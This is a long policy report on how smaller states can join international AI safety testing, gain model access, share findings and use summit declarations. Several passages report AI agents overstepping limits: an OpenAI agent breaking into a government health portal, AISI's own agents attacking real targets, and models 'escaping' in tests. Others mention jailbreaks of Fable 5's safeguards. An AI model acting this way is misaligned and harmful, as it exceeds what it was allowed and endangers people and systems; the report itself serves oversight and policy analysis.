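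Much of the detail behind the Network's guidance is in a US guide, NIST AI 800-2, which was still a draft open for public comment in February 2026. A country that cites the guidance in a rule therefore relies partly on a text that an American agency can rewrite. The Network points out that the EU's Code of Practice also requires tests to be valid and reproducible. A developer's report that meets the Code should meet many of the guidance's requirements, so a smaller state that accepts EU safety files can use the guidance as a checklist when reviewing them.

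### What a smaller state gains

The most certain gain from joint testing is skill. For the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, graded the Kiswahili results and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. Its officials worked through the same disagreements as the British and Singaporean teams, which is good practice for reading a developer's report. A government does not need a large institute to take part. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the language test, including a national research agency, a university institute and small specialist groups.

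Joint testing also gives members ways to compare their work. The pilot showed that two competent teams can report scores several points apart without either knowing why. Once members share software, logs and grading rules, a Korean official can interpret a Singaporean result and repeat the test if it looks wrong. Smaller states could then avoid a lot of duplicated work, because one could test a new model in one field while its partner covers another. They would still need some trust in each other, since a partner can follow the method and still make mistakes.

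Smaller states may gain most from joint testing in languages that developers neglect. In the pilot, the US institute tested the model in fourteen languages but gave it reasoning examples only in English. In discussing the results, Network members noted that working with native speakers might make such tests more balanced. In the February exercise, the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm. That gap would matter more to a Kenyan bank choosing a model for its chatbot than either model's English score. In the agent test, Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili were among the languages in which machine graders were least reliable, so speakers of languages like these have to do the grading themselves. A joint exercise gives them a method and other graders to consult.

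The evidence on whether models are less safe outside English is mixed. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English in the February test, but on privacy the English answers were worse than those in several other languages. In the agent test, English results were better for one model but not for the other. A ministry therefore cannot assume that models are less safe in its language and has to test each model.

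### What it does not give

A joint result has no legal effect, and members have not agreed what score would be good enough. The Network said the results of the February exercise should not be taken to show whether any system was safe or fit for release. A shared pass mark would also have been risky. If the law had required 95 percent on the pilot's maths test, the same model would have passed in the United States, failed in Britain, and in Singapore failed before the correction and passed after it.

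Vij and colleagues include a chapter of lessons for developers, such as how models sometimes give a warning and then help anyway, but developers have no obligation to the Network to read it, reply or fix anything. The reports do not identify which model got which score, so a health ministry cannot use them to decide which model to avoid. A government that took part may know the names, and before joining an exercise it should ask whether it may share them with its own regulators.

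Among the members' testing bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, and it helped to run the July 2025 hacking tests a year before that power took effect. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the office's role as a contribution to science and does not mention enforcement. No regulator is publicly known to have based a decision on a joint result, and neither this article nor the Network's accounts of the exercises mention such a decision. A regulator may have made one without announcing it, but it would be hard to defend in court because the exercises tested old models, did not name them and used small samples.

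Singapore has come closest to giving test methods an official role. In 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit private firms that test AI systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). It has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. If other countries adopt the standard, their laws could cite it, which would give legal force to methods that began in a testing institute. But w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* traces the proposal to Singapore's domestic testing tools, so the Network's part in it is at most indirect. Accreditation also applies only to the testers, so a company that gets a bad result from an accredited firm can continue as before.

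A smaller state has to supply the missing parts through its own law. Suppose Kenya's central bank decided that no bank may use a chatbot in Kiswahili until it has passed a safety test. The central bank could take the method from the Network and the prompts from the February exercise, rewritten by Kiswahili speakers. It would have to set the pass mark itself before seeing any scores and specify what happens when a chatbot fails. It would also need the exact model and settings each bank uses, because testing the model alone would reveal little about the finished product. With 156 questions, the margin of error of eight points would leave many chatbots too close to the pass mark to judge. Reducing it to three points would take about a thousand questions. A partner institute could run the same test to check the result, but only the central bank could order the chatbot shut down.

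## Getting access to models and exchanging sensitive findings

The Network's exercises used models that were already public. A government that wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer's cooperation, and since the summer of 2026 it has sometimes needed the US government's consent too. An institute can get early access in four ways.

| Route | What the testers get | For how long | Who can end it |
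|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | The unreleased model, sometimes with help from the developer's staff | Usually some weeks before release, and longer if agreed | The developer, or its home government |
| Arrangement through a larger state | A part in that state's tests, or its findings | As long as the larger state has access and wants to share it | The larger state or the developer |
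| Condition of public purchasing | The product the government is buying, with its settings | From the bid to the end of the contract | Either side; the seller can also decline to bid |
| Legal duty | Whatever the statute lists; in the EU, the model and if necessary its source code | As long as the model is on the market | The legislature or a court; the developer can leave the market |

Most early access has come from agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024. These non-binding memoranda covered testing before and after release, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements and added three more companies by May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI)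 relies on similar voluntary agreements.

Companies sign access agreements partly because they get free expert testing. AISI has about 100 employees, who have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They tell the developer, which tries to fix the gaps and reports back. A ministry with five staff has much less to offer and will find such an agreement hard to get.

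It could instead work through a larger state. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. This has become harder to repeat. The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the US government a head start of up to 30 days and lets it help choose which trusted partners see a model next. In return the government accepts nondisclosure terms, and its method for judging a model's hacking ability is classified, so American officials may know something about a model that they cannot tell an ally.

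A government gets less access to models through purchasing, but it can try this without anyone's permission. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Chile could make similar testing a condition of its own contracts. The tests would show how the product behaves in Spanish with the settings Chilean ministries use, but they would normally take place after the model's public release.

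A legal duty is the only route to model access that doesn't depend on goodwill, but it became clear in 2026 that another government could forbid developers to comply. Suppose Korea required developers to submit models before release and the US government forbade a developer to share one. The developer could not release that model in Korea without disobeying one of the governments, so it would probably keep it out of the country. This would protect Koreans from an untested model, but Korean testers would still have no access to it.

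### What early access gave Britain

*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only non-American body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. About a week later, UK ministers used AISI's tests in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies that the model was substantially better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. Few governments could have given such a specific warning so soon. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised regulators on defences.

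Early access did not give Britain a say over release. AISI also tested two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before Anthropic launched them in June. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), one peer said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards, including a way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. When asked for a statutory power to delay such launches, she pointed to existing regulators.

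Anthropic's account is more favourable but may not contradict the peer's. The company says that AISI, the US government and other testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers could still have found several narrow ones, and under a voluntary agreement the company decides whether those are serious enough to postpone the launch.

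### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, it received a US export control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

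Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned that the effects went beyond people who log in to Claude, because sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents may send requests to a model without their users knowing. A smaller state should therefore know which models its public services depend on, including models built into products from other suppliers, and which substitute each service would use.

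The government imposed the controls in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

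American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department approved its release to "certain trusted partners", as the commerce secretary called them in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to give other partners, including foreign ones, access to Mythos 5.

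Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for tests, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It announced no similar package for other countries. A smaller state has little chance of getting most of this, but it is worth asking for notice of jailbreaks, which the company could provide with almost no effort.

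The directive came ten days after an executive order that expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-approval of new models. The government has since acted mostly through requests. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts that in July two sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, while the White House called participation voluntary. A foreign institute can ask Washington to reconsider such a request, but it has no published rule to cite and no decision to appeal.

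### How Britain lost access and regained it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Some officials in London suspected that Washington had requested this but had no confirmation, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

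Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but stressed that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the request was made because the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and because the developers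 were American companies, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also reports. The official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished testing each model first. The most likely explanation for Mythos 5.1 is that Anthropic complied with a request from Washington, though it never said so publicly.

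The damage from losing early access depended on how each model was released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna had gone on general sale on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). British testers had lost their head start on these models but could now open an account like anyone else. Nobody in Britain could buy Mythos 5.1. Developers restrict release when a model is unusually dangerous, so an institute that loses early access loses all access to the most important models.

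Britain was still without Mythos 5.1 on 22 September, despite its close relations with Washington in other fields. That day, Andy Burnham was due to announce a partnership between British and American defence bodies on military AI, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped it, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The next day Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked about future access, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according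 to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Parliament could not have followed these events from official statements alone. In January 2026 an MP had asked whether AISI received early access to the latest models from four companies, and Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Secrecy before a launch protects the company's plans, but there is less reason for it afterwards. An institute could publish a list three months after each major release, showing whether it had the model early and for how many days, so that any withdrawal of access would become public without a leak.

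Other smaller states can expect less warning and less lobbying power than Britain had. An institute that negotiates its own agreement should ask the developer for written notice when it withholds a model, including whether a government asked it to. The agreement should also settle how many days the testers get, whether they can test with the safeguards off, and which partners may see the results. These terms would not bind the US government, but the institute could quickly tell its minister what had happened and whom to persuade.

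A small institute also needs a fallback if it cannot get access to closed models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A small institute can test such models without permission and learn roughly what the best closed ones could do half a year before. This would help it plan defences, though the information would have come too late for a warning like Britain's in April. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the gap may differ for biology or for models that act on their own.

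### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

Britain has also signed agreements with other smaller states, including Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. The two most recent agreements differ considerably in wording. In October Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership, in a text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer printed. On 12 November the British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

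| Subject | Britain and Canada | Britain and Norway | What outsiders can check after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Will collaborate on interoperable AI security standards and identify priorities for international ones | Explore more dialogue on interoperable governance | A published standard or list of priorities |
| Sensitive information | Will enhance sharing, using Five Eyes channels where appropriate | Explore exchanging knowledge of capabilities and risks, and sharing best practice, including through the two cybersecurity agencies | Very little, unless the governments publish a count of reports |
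| Testing | Will establish regular exchanges; will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations | Explore sharing best practice on testing and other practical cooperation | Meeting dates, number of staff exchanged, a joint test report |
| Legal effect | Not mentioned | No rights or obligations; subject to available resources | Not applicable |

The Canadian text is firmer. Ministers say that the two countries "will" set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, so a member of parliament can ask in October 2027 how many have taken place. The two governments promise only to explore coordinated evaluations. The ministers also hope that interoperable standards will "enable recognition" of good security practices, which falls far short of Canada accepting a British safety assessment as proof of compliance with Canadian law.

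In the Norwegian statement, the governments only "committed to explore" the six areas of cooperation, so they could fulfil that commitment with a single meeting and then decide not to cooperate in any of them. The statement does name the two ministries that will coordinate the work, so Norwegian journalists know where to send questions. AISI's counterpart is AI Norway, and the cybersecurity agencies are Britain's NCSC and Norway's NSM.

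The largest practical difference is probably membership in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Its members already have secure systems and common rules for handling one another's secrets. Norway is not a member. Its statement provides for exchange between the two cybersecurity agencies, which also handle secrets, but does not mention a channel for sensitive reports about AI.

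Neither text has a deadline or a budget, and neither promises access to a model. Britain could not easily have promised access, because developers and Washington can end its own early access. Past agreements suggest there may be little joint testing either. AISI has announced partnerships with institutes in several countries since 2024, but apart from the Network's exercises, all the joint model evaluations on its list of updates are with the American institute. The most recent, in July 2026, assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

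It would be better to judge either agreement by whether one country has changed something because of what the other told it. Each pair of governments could publish one example a year, such as a safeguard that a developer repaired after a Canadian report or a warning from London that reached Norwegian hospitals, without revealing the test behind it.

### What gets in the way of sharing findings

A company that lets an institute test an unreleased model expects the institute to protect trade secrets, such as the model's unannounced abilities and the design of its safeguards. The UK government says AISI's findings inform its work with companies, national security partners and international counterparts, so some findings reach other countries. A smaller partner will usually get the conclusions but not the transcripts or the prompts that got past a safeguard. It can get more if the institute,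 when first negotiating with the developer, gets it to agree to a list of partners who may see full results.

Classification causes a different problem, because the people who need a warning often have no security clearance. A finding about attacks on water systems does little good if officials in Oslo can't share it with the people who run those systems. Britain dealt with this in April by publishing its conclusion about Mythos with advice on what to do. Partners could likewise attach to every classified report a short version that a hospital's IT manager is allowed to read.

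Even willing partners have limited staff time. Each new agreement takes time from AISI's roughly 100 people, who also test models and publish research. They have also had to make their testing systems more secure since their own agents attacked real targets during a test. A small country that asks for a general exchange of knowledge will get a few video calls, but AISI's managers can put a single project in a work plan, such as testing one model in Norwegian with two named people on each side.

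AISI's own incident also raises the question of liability. British and Norwegian ministers have not said who would pay for the damage if a Norwegian official ran a test on British computers and the model broke into the systems of a company in Spain. The British–Norwegian statement creates no obligations. Before they share a test system, partners should agree in writing who would pay for such damage, and who would answer a developer's complaint if a preliminary result leaked and turned out to be wrong.

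Finally, the two sides seldom bring things of equal value. AISI has skilled testers and usually gets early access to models. The November statement lists clean energy and secure digital infrastructure among Norway's strengths, which would help Britain more with computing than with testing. Cavanaugh and Singer advise Britain itself to build up companies that the United States and China need, so that it has something to offer in return for access to their models. Few countries can do that quickly, but most can offer native speakers of languages that developers neglect, and reports from their own hospitals and banks about how models fail in daily use.

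Suppose the five officials in Calder, the invented state whose recognition clause appeared earlier, find a phrase that switches off the safeguards of Ridgeway's model in Calderan. They could follow a common practice in cybersecurity, where the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publication, so that the maker has time to repair it. Calder would send Ridgeway the phrase and allow it 30 days. On the same day, it would tell its partner institutes that a serious flaw exists in one language, without sharing the phrase, so that they could check their own languages for the same weakness. After the repair, it would publish what happened. This would protect Ridgeway's secrets and give Calder's partners a finding they could not have made without Calderan speakers.

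### Warning each other about incidents

Governments can share test results at monthly meetings, but they need to warn each other sooner if a model escapes its developer's control. In September 2026 Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Other governments with similar portals would have wanted a warning in June.

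Legal reporting deadlines don't solve this, as the example of the pumps in Santiago showed. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that in October a new American task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. A foreign government may still depend on someone passing the report on.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) looks at how three other fields handle such warnings, all of which decided in advance who contacts whom. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even if the facts are still uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue over definitions during an emergency. In the United States, agencies responsible for critical industries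 run permanent communication channels with the companies in those industries.

Mengesha concedes that AI is harder to fit into such a system because AI incidents often have no clear category. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for what they would do if a given event occurred. Governments could reward good plans, for example by making them a condition for public contracts. The plans could be vague, because companies prefer to keep their options open, and nobody has yet tried such a registry for AI. A smaller state can swap plans with a single partner without waiting for a registry, and see where the plans conflict.

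The emergency mechanism that the United States and China have been discussing was still not operating in mid-November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had talked about it in September, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA, but senior officials still mostly contacted one another directly. Bessent said the two sides would use the November Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems.

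The mechanism is meant to stop an incident, or a misunderstanding about one, from growing into a security crisis between the United States and China. South Korea or Kenya, for example, would benefit from that but would not take part. A smaller state could ask the American or Chinese government to pass on any warning about a model in use on its territory, and would probably have more success with the government it already shares secrets with.

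Two smaller states can set up their own phone line for reporting AI incidents in a few weeks. They need a number that someone answers at night, an agreed description of the events that justify a call, and a rule that the first call may be incomplete. The caller should give the model's name and version, what it did, and whether it is still running. The two states should also agree beforehand on what the receiving country may tell its hospitals and power companies. Once a year, each could make an unannounced test call about an invented incident and publish how long it took to reach an official who could act on it.

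## Using summit declarations and shared principles

When dozens of governments agree on something, the result is usually a declaration, which leaders endorse but no court will enforce. An official in a smaller state has to advise the minister whether to sign it, and may have to explain to parliament a year later what signing changed.

### How to read a declaration

Readers can judge a declaration by who has to act, which verb describes the action, when the action is due, who checks that it was done, and which governments did not sign.

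In a passage of the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, reprinted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The passage names no company, sets no deadline, assigns no one to check compliance, and commits the governments to nothing beyond that encouragement. At the Seoul summit six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check the companies' websites to see whether they had.

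The strength of a commitment in a declaration depends on both the verb and its object. If a government says it "will publish" a list, others can see whether it did. A government that has "committed to explore" something, as Britain and Norway did in November 2026, can hardly break its commitment. "Recognise" and "welcome" express opinions rather than commitments, and "shall" normally appears only in treaties.

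A country without a frontier developer gives up little by signing a declaration whose duties fall on developers, so signatures from governments with power over those companies matter more. Headline counts of signatories are also unreliable. After the Paris summit, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025) reported 60 signers, counting countries and organisations together, while Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* counted 61 countries. The list in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* has 73 entries, the last fifteen of them bodies such as UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the company Hugging Face.

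### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

| Summit | Notable absences | A result anyone can find | A promise nobody can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None among the countries present | The International AI Safety Report | Risk-based policies in each country |
| Seoul, May 2024 | China, from the ministers' statement | The Network of AI security institutes | Shared thresholds for severe risk |
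| Paris, February 2025 | United States, Britain | An observatory of AI's energy use | Avoiding market concentration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None of the United States, China or Britain | Company pledges on usage data and languages | Wider access to basic AI resources |

Every country at Bletchley signed the declaration, including the United States and China, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It helped that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, as Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* notes. The summit led to an international scientific report, which a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025. A ministry without scientists can use it for free. The governments also promised to build "risk-based policies across our countries", cooperating "as appropriate".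 Many have adopted policies since, but the declaration set up no list or review of them, so nobody can tell which ones came from Bletchley.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific about dangers. They agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it helped people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China is not listed as a signer. The ministers also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contains none. In September 2026 another group of leaders still referred to "capability thresholds" without giving one.

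The Paris summit moved away from safety, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign its declaration. Starmer's spokesman said Britain could not agree to all of the text. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the appetite for significant regulation "appears to have waned". One result of the summit is an observatory on AI and energy, run by the International Energy Agency. France also started a coalition for sustainable AI, which Norway joined, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025). The signers said they wanted to avoid market concentration, but the declaration does not set out how to measure it or give anyone authority to act on it. A footnote in the French text, on the website of the Gendarmerie nationale, limits the declaration to civilian uses of AI and says earlier summits did the same.

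The United States, China, Britain and more than eighty other countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It dealt mostly with development and access to AI, and Emmanuel Macron's speech at the summit, summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), dwelt on India's public digital infrastructure. The most useful result for a smaller state was that frontier companies pledged to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Kenya, for example, can ask each company for its Kiswahili results. The governments also backed a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources, but it contains no amounts or dates.

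### A code, a set of commitments and a treaty

Besides declarations, governments and companies have produced shared principles that are supposed to guide conduct for years.

The G7 published the Hiroshima code in October 2023. Its eleven actions for developers of advanced AI include testing for risks before and after release, reporting what models can and cannot do, protecting model weights and labelling AI-made content. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them, and companies can decline to answer.

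The questionnaire is still useful to a small ministry because every company answers the same questions. Chile's purchasing office could ask each bidder for its latest OECD report and compare this year's answer on incidents with last year's. The code is less useful against harms caused by criminals rather than developers. In the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, the speaker said Norway could not fight AI-enabled fraud alone, but accepted that differing national rules burden global platforms. Labels on AI-made content might help a little if fraudsters' tools apply them.

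The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at Seoul, are narrower and stricter. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. The sixteen included Zhipu AI from China, whose government did not sign the ministers' statement, and four more companies joined later. No official body checks compliance, and because each company sets its own thresholds, it can keep its promise by setting them high.

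The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only binding treaty of the three. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed. A signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it. Switzerland needs new legislation before it can ratify, and the draft is not due until the end of 2026. The Council's treaty website has a table with the current count, which should be cited with the date.

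Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, chiefly against misuse of AI by public authorities. Each state decides whether to apply the same rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national security and most research on systems not yet in use, and the models that escaped in 2026 were still in testing. A government that wants courts and welfare offices to use AI fairly has good reason to ratify, but one worried about frontier developers will get more from the company commitments, although they are not binding.

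### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The full text is on the Finnish president's website. Its 22 signatories are leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Press reports of 21 countries probably count Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed.

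The signers make three requests:

1. Companies should develop open safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

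The first request is addressed to companies, and no signer promises to pass a law, although newspapers described the text as a demand for compulsory testing. As Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the text creates no agency, names no threshold and sets up no testing regime. It also has no dates.

Some countries would have to do more than others to meet the first request, depending on where they are. Eight of the twenty belong to the EU, which already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them. Norway and Iceland are due to adopt the same law. The other ten are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models, so a testing law in one of these ten would be the best sign that signing had an effect.

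Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the usual reason for a smaller state to sign, which is that risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, added that practical work must back this cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore's institute already does such work through the Network.

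More than thirty leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to a commentary by LaForge and Orr that PYMNTS summarised. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of them would rather launch their own text than sign someone else's. That fits Britain, which preferred to work through the G20, and France, which called a UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September. It doesn't explain why the United States didn't sign, since Washington rejects global governance of AI outright.

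France's own text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November, goes further than the September call because companies signed it too. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signers agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Developers promised to give independent experts access and to build in ways to shut models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

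The promised repository is worth watching because people can check whether it exists. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists ten companies among the signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

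### What an international AI agency could do

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution in the third request to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is attractive because the agency has inspectors, but it also shows how hard the new institution's job would be.

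The nuclear agency's inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, physical and hard to make. Model weights would be harder to track because a thief can copy them onto a few disks. Large data centres would be easier for an AI agency to monitor because they need chips and electricity that outsiders can partly observe, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

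The larger difficulty is which countries the agency could inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on that model would have full inspection rights in Kenya and Norway, which have no frontier developer, and few in the United States and China. It would be of some use if training moved to data centres in the Gulf or Scandinavia, but it would not have seen the tests in which American models escaped.

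Other proposals are less demanding. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) includes an essay by Elliot Jones on a "CERN for AI", a shared research organisation like the European physics laboratory. It would need money and scientists but no right to inspect anyone. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chan and Alden warn of a split in technical standards between G7-led and China-led regimes, and of "hollowness" in new bodies such as the UN's scientific panel.

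The UN already has two bodies that could help carry out the September call. Its scientific panel published a brief on loss of human control on the day of the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part, and meets again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments could give the dialogue the call's third function, convening states in an emergency, without founding an agency. They would first have to agree on what counts as an emergency, which the Seoul ministers never finished doing.

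### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented the country in September as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. On 30 November he outlined to MPs what he now calls the Manchester Compact, which he wants leaders to agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

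IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the compact's four principles. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents. Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks. AI should benefit the public, for example in medicine. The AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December 2026.

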